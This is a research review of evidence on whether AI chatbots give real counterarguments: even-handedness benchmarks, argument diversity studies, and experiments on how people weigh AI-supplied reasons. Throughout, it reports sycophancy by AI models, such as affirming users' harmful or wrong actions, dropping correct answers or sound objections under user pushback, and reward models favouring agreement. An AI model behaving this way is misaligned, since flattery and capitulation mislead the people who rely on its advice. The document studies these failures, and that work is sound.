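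A grader model checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low on even-handedness. The grader also records how often the answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the tested model refuses. In the 2025 results, the grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views |
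|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Scores have since risen close to the maximum. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* gives 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. By October, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had reached 99%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

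The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, also ran a small test with 36 pairs of mirror-image requests and a judge from outside Anthropic. The judge found Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. Repeated requests showed stronger signs of lopsided answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The test has too few pairs to confirm a figure as precise as 99%, but it makes it unlikely that Anthropic's result is only due to a Claude grader favoring Claude.

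The score compares a model's two answers only with each other, so a high score doesn't mean that either is a steelman. Two equally long essays full of platitudes would score as well as two brilliant ones.

Scoring models on equal treatment can even favor weaker arguments. On topics where one side has much better evidence, a model that writes the strongest honest case for each side produces an unequal pair and risks losing points, while a model that leaves out some of the better side's evidence avoids that risk. The average over 150 topics can't show how often this happens.

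The rate of acknowledging opposing views seems closer to what someone worried about her own bias would want, but it doesn't distinguish real counterarguments from token opposition. The grader looks for "however" and "although" statements and for passages that present the other side. If someone asks for an essay in favour of a policy, a paragraph against it gives her a counterargument she didn't ask for, but a single "although critics disagree" sentence also counts as acknowledgement. If she asks for the case against her own view, the opposing side is hers, so acknowledging it weakens the case she wanted. Sonnet 5 acknowledged opposing views at nearly double the rate of Sonnet 4.6, which might mean that it offers more real objections or that it hedges more.

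Graders also disagree about what counts as even-handed or as an opposing view. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of pairs of answers, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar Anthropic exercise. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude may give more weight than GPT-5 to whether the two answers match in substance and presentation. According to the notes to Anthropic's *political-neutrality-eval*, Anthropic could align the two graders on opposing views only by counting one as present whenever Claude gave it a probability above 0.1, instead of the usual 0.5. GPT-5 evidently marked opposing views as present in many answers where Claude gave them a probability below 0.5.

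Some of Anthropic's training may also discourage forceful opposition. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained models on character traits that include the belief that it is not Claude's place "to push humans to challenge their perspectives". Another is to avoid writing rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views. Both make sense for a company that doesn't want its product to campaign. The traits needn't apply when someone explicitly asks for a challenge, but a model trained this way could well be gentler than that person would like.

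Finally, politics, public policy and social issues account for only about 5.75% of US conversations on Anthropic's consumer app, according to the company's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). A model that is balanced on gun control might still write weak arguments against accepting a job offer.

### One argument from five models

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' arguments with those of human writers. The human sample has 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in *Room for Debate*, a former *New York Times* series in which invited writers answered the same question, and 448 longer essays from 61 *Boston Review* forums. Versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax wrote 23,381 essays in response to the same questions.

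To compare so many essays, the researchers used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to extract each essay's main argument and supporting arguments. One researcher checked the results for 30 human essays and found that all 30 main arguments and all 134 supporting arguments appeared in the essays. Gemini then compared arguments from the same debate two at a time and labelled each pair as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The first two labels counted as a match. On a sample of 100 pairs, its labels agreed with each of two human annotators 93% of the time on whether the arguments matched.

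An argument is unique if nothing else in its group matches it. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues calculated what would happen if they drew the same number of arguments, *m*, from each group. For an argument with *d* matches in a group of *n*, the probability that none of its matches is in the draw with it is

C(*n* − 1 − *d*, *m* − 1) / C(*n* − 1, *m* − 1),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Averaging this over the group gives the share of arguments that one would expect to be unique.

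For example, in a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, two of the nine people who wrote essays made essentially the same argument. When a draw of five includes one of those two essays, the probability that it leaves out the other is C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35/70 = 0.5. If the remaining seven arguments were all different, the human rate would be (7 + 2 × 0.5) / 9, or 89%. The most typical argument from each of the five models was the same, so their rate is zero.

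| Argument in the cleanliness debate | Human writers (of 9) | Models given only the question (of 5) | Models asked for variety (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep up basic hygiene, but give up the anxious pursuit of sterility | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Teach and enforce hand washing, because it saves lives | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| The obsession began in the 19th century and advertising keeps it going | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Standards of cleanliness differ between cultures, which causes misunderstandings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
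| Suburban rule-following is futile, and grace comes from accepting mess | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Religious purification is a search for the sacred, not a neurosis | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sterility cuts people off from one another | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Americans are not too clean but inconsistent, careful at home and careless in public | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All five models chose the same sensible argument, but it mostly repeats what someone who thinks Americans fuss too much already believes. The best point against that view, that washing hands prevents disease, appears only as a concession. One of the nine writers based a whole argument on that point, but no model did until Kim and colleagues asked for variety.

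In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of the humans' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the *Boston Review*, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. Some of this gap probably comes from how editors choose writers. They have good reason to invite five people who will say different things, whereas nobody chose the models for their disagreements. Five randomly chosen newspaper readers might well repeat one another more than the invited writers did.

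Kim and colleagues also stress that they measured the variety of arguments, not their quality. An argument can be common because it is good. But someone who asks a second chatbot for the case against her plan, in order to be thorough, will often get the first chatbot's case in different words. She may take the agreement as a sign that she has heard the main objections.

Asking one model for several essays that differ as widely as possible raised the share of unique arguments to 45% for GPT, 53% for MiniMax, 58% for Claude, 63% for DeepSeek and 82% for Gemini. Each model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments that the human writers had made, from 50% for Claude to 55% for Gemini, even though Gemini's answers were more varied than the human ones.

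Together, the five models found 73.9% of the writers' arguments, including 98.1% of those that several writers had made but only 67.8% of those that a single writer had made. So a person who uses several models and asks for variety is unlikely to miss a popular objection, but more likely to miss one that only someone with unusual experience would raise. That may be the objection she needs, because she is more likely to have heard the popular ones already.

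Many of the extra arguments matched nothing that any human writer had said. These made up between 40% and 52% of the varied *New York Times* arguments, depending on the model. One of them, that Americans are careful at home and careless in public, seems better than some of the human entries. But an argument that no participant in a debate has made may be one that nobody holds, which would make it an odd basis for a steelman.

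Old debates could have been in the models' training data, so Kim and colleagues looked separately at six *Boston Review* forums from May 2025 to February 2026. There, 84.0% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models'. The gap was smaller than in the *New York Times* debates but still large, so memorised text is unlikely to explain it.

### Generic support and softer positions

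Even when essays shared a main argument, the models' supporting arguments were more alike than people's. In 16 debates where this comparison was possible, 41.0% of people's supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. Asking the models for variety raised their figure to 22.9%.

In another version of the experiment, the models received a human writer's main argument, short biography and tone, and had to write from that person's point of view. This version is the most like a request for a steelman, since the model is told whose view it is defending. When a model wrote for different people who shared a main argument, 18.4% of its supporting arguments were unique on average. The best model, MiniMax, reached 22.2%. Having a person's main argument apparently did little to help the models infer that person's particular reasons for it.

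The models also supported their claims differently from human writers, using what Kim and colleagues describe as general frameworks that are hard to falsify. On cybersecurity, a human writer argued that companies could have prevented breaches with complex passwords and frequent software patching, while MiniMax argued that failures create externalities, harming the public as well as the responsible company. On flooding, a human writer pointed to Hurricane Sandy, while Claude's typical support on another topic began with "research indicates" without naming any studies.

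A reader can easily dismiss a general argument she doesn't want to accept. She can agree that failures have externalities and still think that her own company is careful. A specific claim, such as one about passwords, is riskier to make because she can check it, but it is harder to dismiss if it is true.

The models also took softer positions than the human writers. In debates with two clear sides, 76.1% of the human essays argued strongly for one of them, compared with 63.4% of the models' essays and 66.4% when the models had to vary their answers. The difference is moderate and the labels are rough. One researcher independently labelled 20 essays and matched the automatic labels 70% of the time. Most model essays took a strong position without being told to, so hedging seems to be a tendency that a clearer request might overcome. The similarity of the supporting arguments seems harder to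 fix, because it remained even when the models were given a position to defend.

The essays' structure also suggests this. After a paragraph of support, the models moved directly to a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for people, who more often followed one supporting paragraph with another. A reader who doubts the conclusion would probably find a second reason more useful than a policy recommendation.

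Kim and colleagues ran the essays through six automatic evaluators, including two reward models, which are trained on human choices to predict which of several texts people would prefer. All six favoured essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones, by margins ranging from about 60 to 40 to about 75 to 25. When a human essay and a model essay made the same main argument, five of the six preferred the model's in at least 89% of debates. The sixth, trained to judge creative writing, showed no clear preference.

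No people took part in this comparison, so it doesn't show what readers would have chosen. It may help explain why the models write as they do, since developers use reward models in training. If reward models score familiar, smoothly written arguments higher, a model trained on those scores will drift towards such arguments. Token opposition would then be partly a by-product of training models to please, which could also contribute to sycophancy.

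### Answering one person's reasons

*Room for Debate* essays answer a question, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to challenge her has usually told it what she thinks and why. The most useful reply would address her reasons. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 46 tests of how well models handle arguments, includes a task closer to this. The models had to reply to 50 posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to change it. They did so with passages from Wikipedia as supporting material.

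Three paid annotators rated the replies from 1 to 5 on how relevant and well argued they were and how well they countered the post. The table gives the average ratings for models the researchers had first trained on counterarguments from the same forum.

| Model | Well argued | Countered the post | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 22B | 3.49 | 3.49 | 2.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.23 | 3.19 | 2.65 |
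| Mistral 7B | 3.12 | 3.12 | 2.53 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2.25 | 2.47 | 1.98 |

Every model got its lowest rating for relevance. When Mistral 22B was trained on the other tasks in the collection but not on this one, its ratings fell to 2.68 for argument, 2.81 for countering and 2.22 for relevance. All four models trained this way did better at countering than at arguing well. Ajjour and colleagues infer that models without the specific training are better at taking the opposite side than at supporting it, which fits the description of token opposition.

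However, these models are much smaller than the ones behind popular chatbots in late 2026, so the ratings don't show how well a current model would do. Having to use Wikipedia passages may also have drawn the replies off the subject. The annotators didn't rate any replies written by people, so nobody knows whether an ordinary forum user would score higher than 2.67 for relevance.

*ArgBench* also tested its strongest model, GPT-4.1, on counterarguments, but scored its replies only automatically, by how similar they were in meaning to human ones. GPT-4.1 scored 0.821, and Mistral 22B scored 0.825 after training. This score barely separates good replies from bad. Phi-3.5-MoE scored 0.791, even though the annotators had rated its replies more than a point lower than Mistral 22B's for argument.

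The newer evidence on relevance is better but less direct. In the *Question Time* study, people found the model's answers more relevant than the real ones, but an answer can be relevant to an audience member's question without addressing anyone's reasons. A test of rebuttal would need people to write down why they hold a view and then judge whether the reply addressed those reasons.

### As strong as the best human case

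Strength is the hardest of the five properties to test, because someone has to decide what the best human case is. Automatic evaluators rate model essays above human ones, but that may not settle whether the models' arguments are strong. One evaluator, which scored essays on 15 dimensions of argument quality, rated the model's essay above a human essay with the same main argument in 96.2% of debates.

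But models may be bad at judging arguments. Ajjour and colleagues found it the hardest of the five skills they tested, and larger models were only slightly better at it than small ones. Given a few examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.477 out of 1 on tasks such as telling a stronger argument from a weaker one, compared with 0.664 on tasks such as recognising which side an argument was on. Models have become better graders since GPT-4.1 came out in 2025, and some of the tasks are matters of taste on which people also disagree. Even so, a model's approval is weak evidence that an argument would hold up against an informed opponent.

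The human essays also don't always make the best case for their side. The *New York Times* writers had about 350 words each, and some made an unusual point when a stronger one was available. A proper comparison would give a side's own experts time to prepare their best argument, then ask informed people on both sides to judge it against the model's without knowing which was which.

On present evidence, acceptability is the requirement that models meet best. In the *New York Times* debates, 77% of the arguments they gave without special instructions matched one that a human writer had made, and readers find models' reasons about as agreeable as other people's. Models usually commit to a position, though less firmly than human writers do. They most clearly lack specificity, both in the arguments they choose and in the support they give for them. Little research has tested whether current models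 answer a person's actual reasons or make a case as strong as the best human one.

The reply the woman received about her job offer fits this pattern. Its points about funding, her pension and her old field are real objections that a cautious friend would endorse, but they apply to almost anyone leaving a steady job for a small company. None of them addresses her hope of learning more in a small team.

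## How the wording of the request and the user's replies change what the model argues

The woman with the job offer asked for arguments against taking it and got them. If she had written "I'm about to take this job, what do you think?", the same model might have congratulated her. If she had disputed the model's objections, it might have dropped them. Either response could be sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user.

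Agreement alone doesn't prove sycophancy, because users are often right. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) defines sycophancy as agreeing with a user when the model would also have agreed with the opposite stance on the same facts. The woman could test for this by giving the same description of the job in two new conversations, saying in one that she is inclined to accept it and in the other that she is inclined to refuse. If the model supports both decisions, she can learn little about the job from its support.

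### How training can reward agreement

Chatbots probably agree with users partly because of how developers train them. Developers ask people to compare answers to the same request and choose the better one. They use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If the people comparing answers slightly favour those that agree with the user, the reward model will score agreement higher and the chatbot will agree more.

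The effect can be much larger than the preference behind it. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good, and the model agrees half the time before this training. In a standard idealised version of the training, the odds that the model agrees grow by a factor of

(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β),

where β is a setting that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.5, the factor is 2.25 and the model ends up agreeing 69% of the time. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 58 and the model agrees 98% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this limit, and developers can add examples of disagreement to counteract it.

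Some evidence supports this account. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises 2024 work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that sycophancy was common in models trained this way and traced it partly to biases in people's choices. How much these biases contribute is still disputed, as the title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) suggests.

### When the user states a view and asks for an opinion

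People who ask a chatbot about a personal conflict usually tell it their own side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the 11 models they tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts.

In an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. All the posts were by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

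Another test used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions. Among replies that either clearly affirmed the action or clearly declined to, the models affirmed it 47% of the time on average. For the typical model, only 1,432 replies fell into either group, so a user would get open approval much less often than 47% of the time. This makes the result harder to interpret than the Reddit one.

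Cheng and colleagues had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a version that affirmed them and the rest to a version that did not. The affirmed participants rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and about half a point less willing to make amends. No group went without a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from affirmation and how much from the other version making people doubt themselves.

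The affirming version was also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. A chatbot can therefore reinforce a one-sided view without saying anything false. Asking for counterarguments should fix this sort of omission, but people who feel supported have little reason to ask. Participants also preferred the affirming version, and such preferences can feed back into training.

Models also echo users' opinions on public questions. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) tested 13 models in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, from the death penalty to whether the Earth is round. For each topic, Claude Opus 4.6 played one user who supported a claim and another who opposed it. Qwen3.5-397B then judged which side the tested model took in its last reply. A model counted as sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing with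 both users.

When users stated their views and asked for the model's opinion, the median model agreed with users on both sides of 50% of topics. Most models kept the same position on established science, but nearly all the large models agreed with the user's stated view on euthanasia, online betting and veganism. Users pressed for an answer over five rounds, so the rate could be lower for a first reply.

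*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a finding that sycophancy increases as users go from asking a question to making a statement to expressing a conviction. The woman might ask "Is this a good job for someone in my position?", which leaves open which answer she wants to hear, or she might reveal it by writing "I think this is a good job" or, more strongly, "I'm certain this is the right job for me".

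Presenting the view as someone else's may also help. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared opinions users stated as their own with the same opinions attributed to a third person, such as a professor of computer science. According to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the first-person versions produced more sycophancy, so the woman might get a franker answer by describing the offer as a friend's. However, the experiment tested claims from a supposed expert, not a friend's plans, so the benefit may not carry over.

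Asking follow-up questions is a less dependable remedy. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) examined relationship advice from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, including advice on stories retold from the other partner's perspective. With Gemini, follow-up questions could lead the model to validate the user's feelings less but agree more strongly with the user's moral stance, so a reply could be more one-sided even though it sounded less sympathetic.

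### When the user asks for the opposing case

Asking for the opposing case should weaken a model's tendency to agree with the user, since she now wants disagreement. But her message usually still reveals her own view, and the model can comply with objections too mild to make her doubt it.

No one appears to have published a direct test of whether asking for counterarguments removes a model's slant toward the user's view, so the evidence comes from similar instructions. A direct test would ask a model for the case against one plan on behalf of two users, one committed to the plan and one with no stake in it. Judges would compare the two cases without knowing which user each was written for. If the committed user got a weaker case, the request would not have removed the slant.

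The closest evidence is in *FIGS* (2026), which tested eight models in multi-turn conversations, with and without an instruction to prioritise accuracy. The models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6, Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The instruction clearly reduced sycophancy in all eight but did not eliminate it.

The instruction also made seven of the eight models significantly more likely to be too cold towards the user, and about half of the new failures of this kind were severe. A person who asks for bluntness may therefore get harshness unrelated to the quality of her plan. If she mistakes it for a strong objection, she could become less confident for no good reason.

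Asking for accuracy also differs from asking for opposition because it lets the model agree when the user is right. If a user asks for the case against a good plan, the model has to come up with objections anyway. Someone who wants a better judgement may therefore be better off asking for accuracy.

Another approach is to ask the model to question its own answer. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, took the idea from research on considering the opposite. In July 2025, he asked GPT-4o questions and followed each answer with "could you be wrong?"

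Hills asked GPT-4o about the claim that people who face too many options choose less often or are less satisfied with what they choose. It explained the effect, gave evidence for it and suggested ways to avoid it. It did not mention that the effect often fails to replicate, or that an analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect of almost zero. When Hills asked GPT-4o whether it could be wrong, it brought up the controversy. In another conversation, GPT-4o had paired "home" and "children" with the name Sara and "salary" and "career" with John. When asked the same follow-up question, it pointed out that it had relied on gender stereotypes.

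Hills ran each example more than ten times with similar results, and found much the same with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The examples show that a model can leave out evidence it can supply. But Hills chose questions whose first answers were already known to be lacking, and he did not measure how often the follow-up made answers better or worse. The follow-up might produce as much doubt about a sound answer.

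The timing of this question also matters. A woman who asks "could you be wrong?" just after the model has praised her plan is inviting objections to it, but if the model has just warned her about the company's funding, she is inviting reasons to ignore the warning. She will probably be more tempted to ask after the warning.

### When the user argues back

The model may drop even a strong objection as a conversation goes on. In a hypothetical exchange, the model first warns the woman that the company's money runs out in March, two months after she would start, and advises her not to sign until she has seen proof of new funding. She answers that the founder told her he isn't worried. The model calls this reassuring, but adds that it might still be worth asking about funding at some point. She writes that she has thought hard about the decision and trusts him. The model then praises her judgement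 of people and calls the move well considered, without mentioning that the money runs out in March.

Nothing she wrote answered the objection. A founder would probably say he wasn't worried even if he hadn't found new investors, so his confidence is very weak evidence. If she had reported a signed investment agreement, the model would have been right to withdraw the warning. Someone who reads only the third reply can't tell whether she reported an agreement or just the founder's confidence, and she may remember considering the objection and dealing with it.

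Nogueira and colleagues report a conversation in which a simulated user argued that abortion should be decriminalised. By its fourth reply, Claude Opus 4.6 had called the argument strong and written "I'll stop playing devil's advocate", adding that pretending otherwise would be dishonest. Nobody had asked it to take the opposing role, so it might have kept the role longer after an explicit request. Because one conversation isn't enough to tell an honest concession from a sycophantic one, the researchers ran each topic with users on both sides.

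In these debates, the users argued for their side over five rounds, with facts, examples and growing intensity, and never asked what the model thought. The table shows the share of topics on which a model ended up agreeing with both users.

| Model | Users asked for an opinion | Users argued their side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 32% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% |
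| Grok 4.2 | 45% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 79% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% |
| Median of all 13 models | 50% | 79% |

Some of this could be ordinary persuasion, since the users presented real arguments. Even so, a model that ends up supporting the death penalty with one user and opposing it with another is a poor test of either user's view. Most people argue less skilfully than Claude Opus 4.6, but Nogueira and colleagues found that the user's skill seemed to matter only when the model already had an opinion. On topics where it started out neutral, a weaker arguer could apparently persuade it just as well.

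Claude Haiku 4.5's result shows that developers can train models to mirror users much less. In the debates, the model either stayed neutral or opposed both users on about a fifth of the topics. But if a model opposes everyone, its objections depend on the user's opinion as much as flattery does, and someone seeking counterarguments would hear them whether their view was right or wrong.

It is easier to tell when a model should have kept its answer if the question has a known answer. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a report on how well models answer questions about climate change. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and finally with invented evidence. Every model changed some correct answers. Das (2026) reports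 in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so when the user first disagreed, before they had offered any evidence or claimed any expertise. If 33 out of 100 correct answers changed, for example, about 26 would have changed at that point.

Older models also gave in easily when users challenged them. In 2024, Laban and colleagues found that models reversed about 46% of their answers when the user asked "are you sure?" A 2026 University of Arizona study tested seven models that newer ones have since replaced: DeepSeek-R1, Meta's Llama-3-70B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. University of Arizona News' *Study* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm false statements that a user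 kept repeating, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely.

All seven models were more easily misled on obscure topics, and some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same falsehood. DeepSeek-R1 appeared to be the most persuadable when users argued more forcefully, but this was mainly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers could not reliably interpret.

Asking only "are you sure?" seems to have less effect on later models. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), it changed 4% to 11% of answers. When the user asserted something false, the rate rose to between 15% and 34%. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model that performed best in single exchanges, gave up correct answers in 18% of trials. These tests used different questions from the 2024 work, so the figures don't measure exactly how much models have improved.

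The newest models still give in to users. In September 2026, the eight models in *FIGS*, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were often sycophantic without the accuracy instruction, and about a third of these failures were severe. In December, Illingworth (*I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, 2026) tried to get Claude, Gemini and the free version of ChatGPT to accept false claims about climate change. None changed its answer at the first objection, and Claude and Gemini called the claims false throughout. ChatGPT stopped calling them false in five of its nine conversations, and in four of those five it stopped after Illingworth said he was a climate scientist.

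This test included only 27 conversations, so it can't establish how often each chatbot gives way, but it suggests that the climate report's results may not apply equally to every product. Illingworth points out that the report names only two of the 15 models it challenged and gives no separate results for any of them. His results on claimed expertise also differ from those of *When Truth Is Overridden*, which found that users' stated level of expertise made almost no difference.

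What a user asks about can matter more than which chatbot they use. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) estimated that, in multi-turn medical conversations, the odds of a sycophantic answer were about 16 times as high for a question especially prone to sycophancy as for an average question, and about 5.6 times as high for an especially prone model as for an average model. So a chatbot that keeps its position on climate change may still give in to the user about a job offer.

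Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can also give in to the user. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested such models over eight turns of pressure. In the strongest of them, the most common failure was that the written steps still reached the correct option but the final answer switched to the wrong one. Most users read only the final answer, so they would miss the argument against their view.

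A model that never changed its answers would be a poor adviser too, since some of them are wrong. Whether pushback helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If it was right a fraction *a* of the time, abandons correct answers at a rate *c* and corrects wrong ones at a rate *r*, then pushback on every answer improves accuracy only when

(1 − *a*)*r* > *ac*.

A model that starts with 90 right answers out of 100 ends up with more only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than nine times the share of right answers it abandons. If it abandons 10% of its right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones, it loses nine and gains five. On harder questions, where it starts with 50 right answers, it loses five and gains 25 at the same rates.

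Researchers disagree about how often models correct themselves. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that self-correction outweighed sycophancy when models had enough space to finish reasoning. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges containing no new information made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. The type of question may explain the difference, because further reasoning can reveal a mistake in a calculation but can't supply a date the model never learned.

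People defending a plan dispute the points they dislike and leave the rest alone, and neither experiment captures this. Suppose a reply gives the woman four sound reasons to take the job and four sound reasons to refuse it. She argues only with the reasons to refuse, and each time the model drops, on average, a quarter of those that remain. After two rounds, an average of 2.25 reasons to refuse are left, alongside all four reasons to take the job. This would happen even if the model dropped reasons to take the job just as easily when challenged, because she never challenges them.

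## Whether reasons supplied by an AI work like reasons one thinks of oneself

In the classic experiments on considering the opposite, people thought of the contrary reasons themselves, whereas someone who asks a chatbot is given them. A chatbot should help at least as much if people in those experiments benefited from having the reasons, but reading its list may do little if the benefit came from searching for them.

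### What changes when someone else supplies the reasons

A reader who is given reasons against her plan doesn't have to struggle to think of them, so she can't mistake that struggle for a sign that the plan is sound. She may also learn things she didn't know. The car experts who argued against a suggested price could draw on years of experience, but the woman with the job offer could not have worked out just by thinking that the company's money runs out in March.

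When someone who wants a job thinks of her own objections to taking it, her desire for the job can also influence which ones she chooses. Asked for two drawbacks, she could pick minor ones, such as the commute and the coffee. An AI model doesn't have a stake in the job, although it may produce mild objections that please her.

On the other hand, she might barely read what the model writes. Hansen and Lind, in *When Experts and Students Disagree*, built a chatbot to help doctors predict how well stroke patients would recover. One version added a message prompting users to consider other outcomes. Of the ten students who tried both versions, six noticed no difference. Three neurologists preferred this message to the chatbot's other prompt, to review the patient's data first, but none changed an answer. The test was tiny, and the message prompted people to think of alternatives without supplying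 any. Still, people can easily overlook text on a screen when they don't have to respond to it.

Some evidence also suggests that people don't discount an objection when they know a machine wrote it. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. The messages were equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI or a human expert, even though most participants believed the label.

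People can find an AI's reasons convincing and still act as they would have without them. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants make a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants found the chatbots more convincing than the human advisers, and the chatbots shared more facts, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

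The opposite danger is that people adopt the supplied reasons too readily. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) gave 130 people two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one, pulling a switch diverts the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge. Participants judged whether each act was appropriate, then read a counterargument from ChatGPT. About 32% reversed their judgement on the switch and 37% on the footbridge.

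These reversals can't all be corrections, because ChatGPT argued against whichever answer a person had given. Two people who started on opposite sides could have swapped answers. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered without a counterargument, so some people might have changed their minds without one.

People who had been less confident in their judgement, or had found it harder to make, were more likely to reverse it, which is reasonable. But in the footbridge case, older adults with lower scores on a test of cognitive ability were also more likely to reverse theirs. Tamura and colleagues suggest that people with limited cognitive resources may rely on the model for some of their thinking. General trust in AI did not predict who reversed their judgement, so being sceptical of chatbots may not offer much protection.

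### Advice compared with questions

In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team, a British company that applies behavioural science to policy, compared a chatbot that gave advice with one that prompted people to think for themselves. Its report, *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), describes the experiment, which involved 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. The chatbot, Pip, ran on Gemini Flash 2.5.

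BIT randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first had no AI, and the second could consult Pip if they wished. The third had to send Pip at least one message before answering each question. The fourth had to do the same, but BIT had instructed their version of Pip to ask open-ended questions and not give solutions. Its suggested questions included "What if you looked at this from the opposite perspective?"

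Everyone answered four questions, each of which came in two versions. The difference between answers to the two versions measured bias.

- *Sunk costs.* A volunteer has booked a hotel room for a club meeting, and a library then offers a better room free. Half the participants read that they had already paid a non-refundable £300, and half that they had paid £30 and still owed £270.
- *Outcome bias.* A taxi driver knows that one route to the airport makes drivers late 11% of the time and the other 15%. He takes the better route. Half read that the passenger caught the flight and half that the passenger missed it, and then they all chose a route for the next trip.
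- *Anchoring.* Participants said whether the number of babies born in the US each day was above or below a random figure, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimated the number.
- *Decoy effect.* Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included the print edition. Half also saw a decoy, the print edition alone for the same price as the expensive bundle.

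The table shows the gap between the two versions of each question. For the decoy question, this gap is the fall in the share of people choosing the cheap subscription. Some figures are sums of coefficients from BIT's regressions.

| Gap between versions | No AI | Could consult Pip | Had to consult Pip | Pip asked questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
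| Outcome bias | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Anchoring (median estimate) | 24,000 births | 10,000 births | 2,000 births | 20,000 births |
| Decoy effect | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |

Compulsory advice sharply reduced three of the biases but tripled the decoy gap. Pip's questions had no statistically significant effect on any of the four biases.

The decoy result shows how supplied reasons can do harm. When BIT tested the question, Pip could correctly identify the decoy and explain that it pushes people towards the expensive bundle. Pip would then recommend that bundle as the most logical choice because it was obviously better than the decoy. Without the decoy, Pip could mistake the high price for an anchor and steer people to the cheap option. A user might well trust advice that named a bias, even when the recommendation resulted from that same bias.

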